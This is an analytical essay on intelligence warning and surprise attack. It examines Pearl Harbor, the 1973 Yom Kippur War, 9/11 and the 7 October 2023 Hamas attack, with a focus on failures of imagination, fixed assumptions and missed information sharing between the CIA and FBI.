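# Anticipating unprecedented threats: imagination, information sharing and contingency planning in intelligence

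## How warning of surprise attack is supposed to work

Warning intelligence is the effort to alert a government to a danger early enough for it to act. The threat of military attack shaped the field, and the field's best-known cases are failures: the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the North Korean invasion of South Korea in June 1950, the Egyptian attack on Israeli forces in October 1973, and al Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington in September 2001. In each case, officials already had information that pointed towards an attack, but the attack still surprised them.

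*Warning Intelligence* (1987), which Cynthia Grabo based on her thirty years as a warning analyst at the US Department of Defense, dates the specialism to the late 1940s. The Soviet blockade of Berlin prompted American analysts to list the things a foreign state would probably do before going to war, which they called indicators. After being surprised in Korea, Washington set up an interagency Watch Committee, which met at least weekly and lasted 25 years. Grabo argued that the record of warning looks so bleak because a successful warning may prevent the attack, and "a non-event attracts no attention".

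### From information to response

Information has to pass through five stages before it protects anyone. Agencies collect it, analysts work out what it means, someone warns a person with authority, that person decides what to do, and forces or agencies carry out the decision. Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a similar chain devised by Thomas Mahnken, in which the warning and the decision are a single step.

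The early steps of warning worked before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead. Russian troops then massed near the border, and field hospitals went up nearby days before the first bombardment. The process failed at the decision stage in Germany and France, which, in Copple's account, were caught off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

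The first two links, collection and analysis, both failed at Pearl Harbor. US forces did not make full use of their available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet, an omission that Grabo thought decisive. She traced such collection failures to a poor assessment of the threat, since people do not search for a fleet they do not expect. Analysis failed when the Japanese carriers went radio silent and Lieutenant Commander Layton, a US naval intelligence officer, assumed from past patterns of radio traffic that they were still in home waters.

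A warning can also stop with the people who first hear it. On 5 July 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, counterterrorism officials briefed representatives of the US immigration, aviation, customs and coast guard services, among others, on the al Qaeda threat. Attendees understood that they could tell their superiors but could not send advisories to the field, though one White House official remembered a looser instruction. The immigration representative asked for a summary she could pass to field offices but never received one.

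The last step failed on the morning of the 9/11 attacks. Leaders in Washington believed that fighter pilots over the capital had orders to shoot down hostile aircraft. The 9/11 Commission found that the order never reached the pilots, who had been told only to identify an aircraft's type and tail.

The middle link is hard because an analyst rarely has one obvious moment at which to speak. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the problem as a choice between alerting the decision-maker now, on a few signals, and waiting to learn more. Waiting leaves less time to respond, but alerting early produces false alarms, which officials remember. Grabo's test of a warning was that the decision-maker must know he has been warned and trust the people warning him enough to act.

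### Strategic and tactical warning

Professionals distinguish tactical from strategic warning. Jack Davis (2003), a research scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, separated them by content in *Strategic Warning*. Tactical warning concerns who will carry out a specific attack, and where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger, and is meant to make officials reconsider how ready they are well before anyone can identify a particular plot. Grabo had earlier separated the two by time, calling warning tactical if the attack had begun or the attacking forces could no longer be called back, and strategic if there was still time for countermeasures.

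The two definitions usually agree, but a spy's report giving the date and target of an attack six months away would be tactical under Davis's definition and strategic under Grabo's. Content seems the better basis for the distinction when threats are unprecedented, because officials often have plenty of general warning but no specifics.

In late June 2001, a threat advisory reported a high probability of "spectacular" attacks in the near term. On 6 August, the CIA told President George W. Bush in his daily intelligence brief that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. Nobody could supply a date, target or method, and most of the specific reporting concerned threats overseas. An article in Small Wars Journal classes both Pearl Harbor and the 2001 attacks as tactical surprises because Washington had long known of the general danger in each case.

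The two kinds of warning depend on each other. At 7:02 on the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, army radar operators on Oahu detected a group of aircraft approaching the island. This was a clear tactical warning, about an hour before the attack. The lieutenant on duty told the operators that the aircraft were American bombers and that they should disregard the contact. Grabo argued that tactical warning tends to be ignored or misread where strategic warning is missing. Hawaii does not fit this pattern perfectly, because the navy had issued a war warning ten days earlier, though its analysts there expected an attack on Malaya.

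Davis compared strategic warning to a homeowner's precautions against burglary. The homeowner can install lights, locks and an alarm, but must pay for them without knowing when, or whether, a burglar will come. He cited scholars who held that a well-prepared government with no specific warning can limit damage better than a warned government that is unprepared. Davis had a stake in this claim because he wanted more analysts assigned to strategic work, but it is still the main reason for thinking that a surprise attack need not be disastrous.

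### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the field the terms "signal" and "noise". Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, wanted to know how the United States had been so unprepared when it could read secret Japanese codes. According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), she found that the country did not see the signals, the pieces of information that pointed to the real danger, amid the noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them.

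Intelligence in 1941 contained a great deal of noise. Some reports marked Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but according to the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, others pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier alarms had come to nothing. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

The signals were also scattered. The navy knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes but did not tell army intelligence in Hawaii. Burning codes is often a sign that a country expects to leave its embassies within days. Both services had orders to share such intelligence with as few people as possible, to protect its sources.

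An adversary can add to the noise on purpose. While the Japanese fleet kept radio silence on its way to Pearl Harbor, stations on land sent false radio traffic to mislead anyone tracking the carriers. Egypt went further, holding yearly army exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts grew used to seeing troops gather there. Two days before it attacked in 1973, Egypt appeared to release 20,000 reservists.

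Nobody can apply Wohlstetter's distinction between signals and noise with confidence until the outcome is known. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote, in a passage that the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes at the start as a caution to its own authors. Once people know how something turned out, they judge it to have been more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. An inquiry that works back from a disaster will nearly always find warnings, but this does not prove that a competent official would have recognised them.

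The 1946 congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor made a criticism that survives this objection better than most. Carl Jensen's *An Analysis of Failure* quotes its finding that officials had sorted Japan's likely moves into probabilities and possibilities. They prepared for the probable move, southwards, and took little or no effective precaution against the possible one. That weakness was visible without hindsight, since everyone had admitted beforehand that an attack on Hawaii was possible. The inquiry's remedy of preparing for any eventuality is less helpful, because governments have limited money and attention. Davis more realistically describes the task as deciding which of many plausible dangers deserve serious preparation.

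### What makes a threat novel

A novel threat makes each part of this work harder. The people who expect it cannot point to a precedent. It has no tested indicators, because nobody has yet watched an adversary prepare such an attack and learned which signs come first. Often no agency is in charge of it, because governments divide responsibility according to the dangers they already know.

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed the last problem in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces the passage, in which Schelling says that surprise includes contingencies that occur to no one and those that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He lists real novelty that the enemy introduces as a separate element, along with procrastination, internal disagreement and bad luck.

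Before the attacks of September 2001, the US government put individual terrorists on trial and used sanctions, deterrence or war against hostile states. The 9/11 Commission observed that al Qaeda, a loose international conspiracy committing crimes on nearly the scale of war, belonged in neither category. Inside the country, no agency was responsible for looking for weaknesses that terrorists might exploit and warning about them. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the attacks, and senior officials were still unsure whether they faced a worse version of ordinary terrorism or something new.

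Novelty is a matter of degree. Hijackings and suicide truck bombs were familiar by 2001, and several officials had already thought of aircraft as weapons. The September 11 attacks were unprecedented in combining these elements at that scale on American soil.

### The four-step method

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies spent decades developing ways to avoid another surprise, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission interviewed leading practitioners and found four elements common to almost all of them:

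1. Think about how an adversary might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify indicators connected to the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences that would deflect the most dangerous possibilities, or at least trigger an earlier warning.

Each step relies on the one before it. Israel had all four in place in 1973, but an error in the first carried through to the rest. Israeli intelligence expected Egypt to begin a war by bombing Israeli air power, as Egyptian doctrine required. It had indicators to match, and an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", which included a long-range strike capability and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. To collect against these indicators, the director of military intelligence followed images and agents' reports from Egyptian airfields. The defence was a plan to call up the reserves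 at least two days before the fighting. But Egypt had changed its plan and sent ground forces across the canal first. There was little to see at the airfields, and a partial call-up began only on the morning of the attack.

The American failure in 2001 was different. The Commission found no evidence that the agencies had regularly applied the method to al Qaeda, except when studying its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear efforts. It concluded that the techniques "were not really tried", rather than that they had failed. The Commission believed that if analysts had worked through a suicide hijacking from the attackers' side, they would soon have seen that the plotters needed someone able to fly a large jet, and suspicious flight training could have become an indicator. That is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and the Commission accepted that nobody can know whether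 any particular step would have defeated the plot.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

That morning, 19 al Qaeda members carrying small knives, box cutters and cans of Mace or pepper spray hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew one into the North Tower of the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 and another into the South Tower at 9:03, and both towers collapsed. A third struck the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US military, at 9:37. The fourth, whose target was the Capitol or the White House, crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03 after passengers who had learned of the other attacks fought back. More than 2,600 people died at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the four planes. The operation cost al Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000.

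The 9/11 Commission, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats that reported in 2004, identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It called the failure of imagination the most important, because it did not believe that leaders had understood the gravity of the threat. The policy failure followed from this, since terrorism was not the overriding security concern of either the Clinton or the Bush administration. The government relied largely on capabilities from the late Cold War. It also lacked a management system for pooling what its agencies knew and using it to assign duties for joint operations.

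Jensen found much the same faults when he compared the official findings on Pearl Harbor, the 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. All three described a lack of imagination, a poor overall grasp of the threat, unshared information, weak planning and training, and indecision. The overlap suggests that these faults may contribute to disasters, but Jensen sorted the findings into these broad categories himself, and he looked only at disasters. Agencies that averted an attack may have had many of the same faults.

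There are four competing explanations for such surprises. The first is that institutions fail to imagine the threat, or imagine it but don't take it seriously enough to analyse it and prepare. The second is that the necessary information exists but no one puts it together, as when the CIA lost track of two future hijackers in Bangkok and did not alert the FBI. The third is that leaders fail to act adequately on warnings. In Davis's reading of the months before September 2001, leaders received the warning and believed it, but did not take protective measures strong enough to match. The fourth, associated with the political scientist Richard Betts, is that governments can make surprise rarer and less damaging but cannot eliminate it.

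## The view that institutions fail to imagine the threat

The fullest case for blaming surprise on a lack of imagination is in chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's report. The commissioners listed many people who had thought of using an airliner as a weapon, but complained that the government had no routine for working out how an enemy would carry out such an idea and giving the result to people who could act on it. They wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

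Very few officials had that job in 2001. The intelligence agencies' 1995 national estimate on terrorism listed Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation as vulnerable. Their 1997 update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, and they wrote no further estimate before the attacks. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had 30 to 40 analysts, but most of their work concerned collecting intelligence. The Center set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

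John McLaughlin, then deputy director of central intelligence, told the Commission that the Center's many papers were far better than anything a new estimate could have offered. The Commission agreed that some of them were very good, but found no complete account of bin Laden's strategy or of how many past attacks his organisation had taken part in.

### Aircraft as weapons

The idea of crashing a plane into a building came up repeatedly in the seven years before the September 11 attacks. In 1994, a private plane crashed on the south lawn of the White House. The same year, an Algerian group hijacked an airliner that it probably meant to blow up over Paris, but may have meant to fly into the Eiffel Tower. Early in 1995, a man involved in the Manila plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and Ramzi Yousef, who had organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center,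 had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.

Two more reports came in 1998. In August, American agencies heard of some Libyans who wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. In September, an informant walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. Nobody could corroborate either report.

Aviation security experts were slow to take up the idea of suicide hijacking. In 1996, President Clinton set up a commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore, which consulted widely inside and outside government. Its report dealt mainly with bombs placed on aircraft and did not mention suicide hijacking, although it criticised lax screening of passengers and what they carried on board.

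The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was responsible for the security of American civil aviation, came closest to imagining the threat. In August 1999, its intelligence office wrote a paper on the threat of bin Laden's followers hijacking a plane and included a suicide hijacking among the main scenarios. The analysts judged it unlikely because it offered no "opportunity for dialogue" through which al Qaeda could win the release of prisoners, above all the cleric Omar Abdel Rahman. They called it "an option of last resort".

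Their reasoning was sound only if al Qaeda hijackers wanted hostages to bargain with. This was natural to believe, since a daily brief for President Clinton the previous December had described such a plan to free Abdel Rahman. CIA analysts might have been able to correct this belief, but they wrote no assessment of how a hijacking might unfold.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian organisation that guards the continent's airspace, also practised against aircraft used as weapons. It assumed they would come from overseas, which would leave time to identify them and send up fighters. Someone proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from abroad would crash into the Pentagon. The planners dropped the idea early on because it seemed too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

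Some individuals anticipated the threat better than their organisations did. A trial lawyer at the Justice Department, apparently unprompted, analysed the legal problems of shooting down an American aircraft in such a plot. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, had worried about aircraft since the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, and in 1998 he ran a paper exercise on a hijacked jet. He told the Commission that his concern came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings. Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a Boeing 747 crashing into the Capitol.

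### Applying the four warning steps

The Commission went through the four steps of the warning method and asked what each would have added in this case.

| Step | What agencies did before September 2001 | What the step could have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Think as the attacker would | The Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon | The insight that plotters needed a suicide operative able to fly a large jet |
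| Choose indicators | The Center drew up none for this kind of attack | A watch for suspected terrorists who trained on large jets or tried to buy advanced simulators |
| Collect intelligence on them | Nobody asked collectors to look for these signs | Proper attention to an FBI report of July 2001 on flight training in Arizona, and to an arrest at a Minnesota flight school in August |
| Adopt defences | The FAA reacted to specific threats, and nobody examined the defences as a whole | Stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, air marshals on domestic flights and new instructions for crews |

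The Commission's argument is most persuasive on the third step. In late August 2001, the director of central intelligence and other senior CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" on Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest in Minnesota. The briefing had no effect on warning. Officials with a list of indicators could have matched the arrest to an entry on it.

The first step is harder to defend, because someone had to pick aircraft out of all the methods al Qaeda might use. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. The Commission replied that terrorists had already used trucks and, in the 2000 attack on the USS Cole, a boat, so a plane was not a great leap. This is reasonable, but the commissioners made the argument already knowing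 that al Qaeda had used planes.

### Schelling on the unfamiliar and the improbable

In his 1962 foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, Thomas Schelling had explained why planners throw out ideas like the Pentagon exercise. He wrote that they tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". In the passage, which SKMurphy quotes at length, he describes circular reasoning. A danger that people have never seriously considered looks strange to them, so they judge it improbable without gathering evidence about how likely it is, and then see no need to consider it seriously.

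The FAA's reasoning was similarly circular. Stephen Marrin, an intelligence scholar at James Madison University, notes in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable III 1* (2023) that the agency knew suicide hijackings were possible but discounted them because it had "no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction". But nobody had asked collectors to look for such indications, so their absence was weak evidence that no group was considering an attack of this kind.

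Schelling also thought that the attack on Pearl Harbor was less improbable than it had seemed. The chance of a raid on Hawaii was the chance of war multiplied by the chance that Japan, once it had chosen war, would attack there. Each chance looked small on its own, but by the end of November 1941 Washington expected Japan to attack and was unsure only of where. Schelling pointed out that striking the American fleet was hardly reckless for a country that had already decided to fight the United States.

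Schelling attributed the mistake to the planners' other duties rather than to stupidity. Influential government planners also manage alliances, handle bargaining between the armed services and defend budgets before Congress, and they find this work easier if they concentrate on a few vivid dangers. He called the result "a poverty of expectations".

Schelling's argument shows that unfamiliarity is poor evidence that a danger is improbable, though most unfamiliar dangers probably are unlikely. He advised planners to allow for a wide range of contingencies, but he also described planners as very busy people and called this a genuine dilemma.

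### Fixed assumptions

Schelling's circle describes officials who have never seriously imagined the attack. Officials can also imagine an attack in detail and still be surprised by it, because they assume something about the enemy that rules it out. For example, the FAA's analysts described a suicide hijacking in their 1999 paper but dismissed it because they assumed that hijackers want to negotiate.

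If officials have not imagined a threat, someone can describe it to them. A fixed assumption is harder to correct, because people who hold it can explain away any scenario they read. They need to ask what they would expect to see if the assumption were false.

### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights, territory Israel had captured in 1967. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. Israel appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of its Supreme Court. In 1974, the Agranat Commission blamed the surprise largely on military intelligence's stubborn attachment to "the Concept", its informal checklist of what Egypt would need before going to war.

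Analysts expected Egypt to wait for long-range weapons, and they believed that Syria would not start a major war without Egypt. Together, these beliefs implied that neither country would attack. Because of the error about Egypt, analysts could also see Syrian forces massing near the Golan Heights and still dismiss the warning.

The belief about Egypt had once been well founded, since it reflected what Egyptian leaders thought. But President Anwar Sadat then decided on a more limited war, in which his army would hold only a strip of the canal's far bank, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. Israeli analysts had a good idea of when Egypt could hope to defeat Israel, but they had not asked whether Egypt might gain from a war that it did not expect to win outright.

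The day before the attack, military intelligence analysts described the Egyptian deployment along the canal in detail but still rated the likelihood of war as low. They did so even though they also knew that the Soviet Union was suddenly evacuating the families of its advisers from Egypt and Syria.

The Agranat Commission recommended removing the head of military intelligence and the chief of staff. It also wanted other bodies to assess intelligence independently, so that one department's view would not go unchallenged. The military created a unit to play devil's advocate.

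### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took another 251 hostage. The Israeli military counted some 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the border fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the military's investigators judged the surprise and collapse worse than in 1973.

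Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, heard of a Hamas plan to invade as early as 2018 but did not consider it a realistic threat, according to its own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). Israeli military intelligence obtained a more detailed version, known in Israel as "Jericho Wall", in May 2022.

The plan went far beyond anything the army had prepared for. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, the most extreme scenario at Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. Hamas broke through the fence at 14 times the maximum number of points in that scenario. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it showed the forces Hamas wanted to build rather than an attack it would soon carry out, even though Hamas was rehearsing the capture of Israeli bases and villages. In November 2022, a Southern Command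 document of about 60 pages devoted a single page to a large above-ground attack, which it described as a "raid" instead of an invasion.

Testimony to a later review panel identified only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence who insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as Sergeant V, warned senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that it was "no longer a plan only on paper", in an e-mail reproduced by IDA, an American defence research institute. The intelligence officer of the Gaza Division reportedly firmly rejected the idea that Hamas would carry out such a raid, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*.

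These judgements rested on the assumption that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. This assumption was harder to test than the conception of 1973, which specified weapons that Egypt would need to go to war. Quiet on the border seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred, but Hamas would also have kept the border quiet if it were preparing a surprise attack. In September 2023, red teams that the army had asked to question the assumption largely agreed with it.

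#### The inquiries

The Israeli military published its main inquiries in February 2025. They described a decades-long "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas, which led senior officers to underestimate its capabilities and intentions, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general who once led Southern Command, then reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries. It released its main findings on 10 November 2025, Lappin reported in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The panel identified six main causes of the disaster, including a gap between the military's perception of Hamas and the real threat, and a failure to deal with Jericho Wall. According to Israel National News, the panel concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. Ynet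 reported that the panel rated only nine of the 25 inquiries as thorough, and graded the one on the military's conception of Hamas as partial or lacking in conclusions.

Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been examining how the military handled Jericho Wall. In his first public remarks, which Israel National News reported in July 2026, he said he was investigating why the military had failed to understand Hamas's plans. His team had not finished. According to its preliminary findings, which the newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed relayed from the Israeli broadcaster Kan, intelligence about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences had arrived from 2016 onwards, but the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted under three successive chiefs of staff.

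In all of these investigations, the military or Shin Bet examined its own conduct, and Numa's mandate does not cover politicians. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack, according to *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026).

Other explanations also fit the findings. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said he did not learn of Jericho Wall until after the war had begun. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version did not know that Israel had discovered its core in 2018. People familiar with the discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops had it known how long Hamas had been developing the plan. The General Staff regarded Gaza's estimated 15,000 rockets as the main threat and devoted most of its intelligence resources to them. Israel knew the danger of rockets from earlier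 rounds of fighting, so this focus fits Schelling's account well, but it was also an ordinary choice about priorities.

### Imagination or low priority

The main objection to the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis of a "failure of imagination" is that the Commission itself wrote that suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". If so many people had thought of it, the problem may simply have been that leaders cared more about other things.

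Much of the Commission's evidence supports this reading. It observed that even the modest effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al Qaeda. A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, "Is al Qida a big deal?" The Belfer Center's *9/11 Intelligence and National Security Twenty Years Later* summarises a paradox of prevention described by Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director, in which governments find it hard to mount a major effort before a disaster, and by the time the need is obvious it is too late.

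Marrin agrees that the Commission was describing a failure of the whole system rather than of individuals, and that the CIA should have applied the warning method. He doubts that doing so would have mattered much. The FAA already knew about the weaknesses. It noted in 1994 that hijackers could threaten people with short knives, which passengers were allowed to carry. But no terrorist had hijacked an American airliner since 1986, the agency thought it had the problem under control, and airlines resisted the cost of tighter security. Marrin argues that unless the analysis had led to the plotters themselves, a better warning would have gone to the same ineffective system.

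Other critics think the Commission's diagnosis was attractive because it was reassuring. An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that intelligence on al Qaeda succeeded strategically but failed tactically, because nobody had uncovered enough about the plot to stop it. The article suggests that this explanation did not satisfy a public that wanted action. The judge Richard Posner disputed the Commission's related claim that presidents Clinton and Bush had received unimaginative options against al Qaeda. In a review quoted in *Institutionalizing Imagination* (Miller, 2015), he replied that the options were "varied and imaginative" but that none was feasible.

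The best answer to these critics is that priorities depend partly on what people can picture. Clarke was among the most alarmed officials in Washington, yet when he asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack, he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands. A government can reasonably spend less on counterterrorism if it expects a few dozen deaths every couple of years than if it expects 3,000 in one morning.

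Officials can give a threat low priority after analysing it or instead of analysing it, and only the second suggests a failure of imagination. An agency that has worked through an attack, counted the cost of defending against it and accepted the risk may have chosen badly, but it did imagine the attack. By this standard, the Commission was right about the intelligence agencies, which never did the analysis. Marrin is more convincing about aviation security, where officials knew that knives could get on board and did not want to pay to stop them. Before 7 October, the Israeli military had a detailed analysis of the enemy's plan but misjudged the enemy, so it failed mainly because it held to a fixed assumption.

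The Commission's report did not explain what blind spots or faulty methods had led analysts to fail. Gary Schmitt, in a chapter for a Hoover Press book on intelligence, found it striking that the Commission did not discuss analysis at any length.

The Commission's proposals also fitted its diagnosis poorly. Its best-known recommendations, a national intelligence director with authority over all the agencies and a national counterterrorism centre, would improve coordination, but neither gives analysts an obvious reason to think more widely. Centralisation could even make the problem worse if it leaves fewer people able to dispute a mistaken assumption, the danger the Agranat Commission had tried to reduce.

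The Commission called imagination the most important failure, but its largest proposals mainly addressed poor coordination. These changes did deal with the failures of management that the Commission had also found, and it wanted the new centre to provide strategic analysis and warning.

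## The view that information fails to reach the people who need it

By January 2000, the US government had the full names of two future September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, and records of their US visas in its files. The two men flew to Los Angeles that month, but nobody in the government started looking for them there until August 2001.

Cases like this suggest that surprise can come from failing to combine information as well as from failing to imagine the threat. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) argued that this happened before the September 11 attacks because the CIA and the FBI had failed to adapt to the end of the Cold War. She counted 23 occasions on which the agencies might have disrupted the plot.

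### Why the agencies did not adapt

Senior officials had recognised the danger from al Qaeda years before the attacks, but their agencies changed little in response. The FBI made terrorism its top priority in 1998, yet only 6% of its staff were working on counterterrorism on the day of the attacks. In December 1998, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, wrote in a memo that "we are at war" and that he wanted no people or resources spared. The 9/11 Commission found that the memo had little effect. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

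Zegart blamed the agencies' structure, culture and incentives. The CIA and the FBI divided their work by territory, which suited spying on embassies and prosecuting local crimes but not following terrorists across borders. Staff saw their job as serving their own agency and were slow to take up new tasks. The agencies promoted people who stayed in their home agency and did its traditional work.

These weaknesses lasted because few people had both the power and the motive to fix them. When agency directors tried, their own staff's habits got in the way. Presidents expected a politically damaging fight with little reward, and other agencies wanted to keep their independence. In 1992 and 1996, the Defense Department and its allies on the congressional armed services committees fiercely opposed bills to reform intelligence.

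Zegart's best evidence predates the attacks, so hindsight is less likely to have biased it than most accounts of the attacks. She examined 12 unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, which made 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. Nearly a third concerned personnel and information sharing. She counted every recommendation equally, and some may have been bad ideas, but later inquiries found many of the same faults.

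An article in Responsible Statecraft disputes the claim that the agencies failed to adapt. It points out that the CIA overcame internal resistance to bring officers from different disciplines together in its counterterrorism centre, and set up a special unit on Osama bin Laden well before he was famous. In early 2001, the intelligence agencies' annual assessment named international terrorism, and specifically bin Laden's group, as the main threat to the country. But creating a specialised office was not enough, because some of the worst lapses in the Mihdhar and Hazmi case occurred inside the bin Laden unit.

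### How officials lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi

The 9/11 Commission listed ten operational opportunities that the CIA and the FBI missed between January 2000 and August 2001. The first seven concerned Mihdhar and Hazmi. In late 1999, the NSA analysed communications linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and intelligence officials suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". The NSA could have found Nawaf's surname in its own database, and the State Department could then have used it to find that he had a US visa, issued in Jeddah at almost the same time as Khalid's. But the NSA waited for other agencies to request such searches, and none did.

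In January 2000, the CIA watched the men meet other al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur. According to Zegart, it photographed Mihdhar and learned his full name, his passport number and that he had a multiple-entry U.S. visa. It did not tell the FBI about the visa or put him on the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted embassies and border officials.

On 8 January, Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man, known as Khallad, flew to Bangkok. The CIA had no plan for following them beyond Malaysia, and its message reached Bangkok after they had disappeared into the city. Four days later, the head of the bin Laden unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing.

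Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. In early March, officials in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the cable, but the 9/11 Commission found that none of them acted on it. The two men settled in San Diego under their real names, with Hazmi listed in the telephone directory, and had numerous contacts with an FBI informant.

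A year after the CIA lost the trail, a source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI recognised Khallad in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. Khallad had since helped direct the bombing of the USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors. The identification connected Mihdhar to a senior al Qaeda figure, but the CIA neither resumed its search for him nor told the FBI's Cole investigators. In May 2001, a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". He could see that Mihdhar had a visa and that Hazmi had gone to Los Angeles. But he was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia and did not ask his FBI colleagues whether the men were in the United States.

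On 11 June, analysts from both agencies met the Cole investigators in New York and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The investigators asked why the people in the pictures had been watched and photographed, but got no answer. Two days later, Mihdhar, who had returned to Yemen the previous year, received a new American visa. He flew to New York on 4 July.

An FBI analyst working at the CIA made the connection in August, after the official who had reread the cables asked her to go through the material in her free time. On 22 August, she and a colleague learned from the immigration service that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. The Commission says that both men were added to the watchlist on 24 August, while Zegart gives the date as 23 August.

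On 28 August, the FBI's New York office received a request to find Mihdhar. The analyst who sent it had labelled it "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The request went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. In Truthdig's interview *America's Dysfunctional Intelligence Agencies*, Zegart explains that such assignments went to the least experienced investigators because convictions advanced careers. The agent checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September, he asked the Los Angeles office for help. That night, FBI staff found Mihdhar's address within a few hours, using only his name and public sources.

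### The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest

In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He had noticed an "inordinate number of individuals of investigative interest" at such schools in Arizona. He asked headquarters to compile a list of flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The 9/11 Commission found that no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. The FBI's New York office also received it but took no action.

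The memo resembles the actual plot less closely than it first appears to. Its author was thinking mainly of someone placing a bomb on an aircraft, and his concern extended to students of aeronautical engineering. The Commission did not believe that acting on his recommendations would have uncovered the plot, and it left the memo off its list of ten opportunities. But it thought that wider circulation might have made the FBI take its next lead more seriously.

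That lead came from Minnesota in mid-August. Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator although he knew little about flying and said he did not want to be a commercial pilot. He could not plausibly explain the $32,000 he had in the bank. An FBI agent in Minneapolis suspected he was planning a hijacking, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa.

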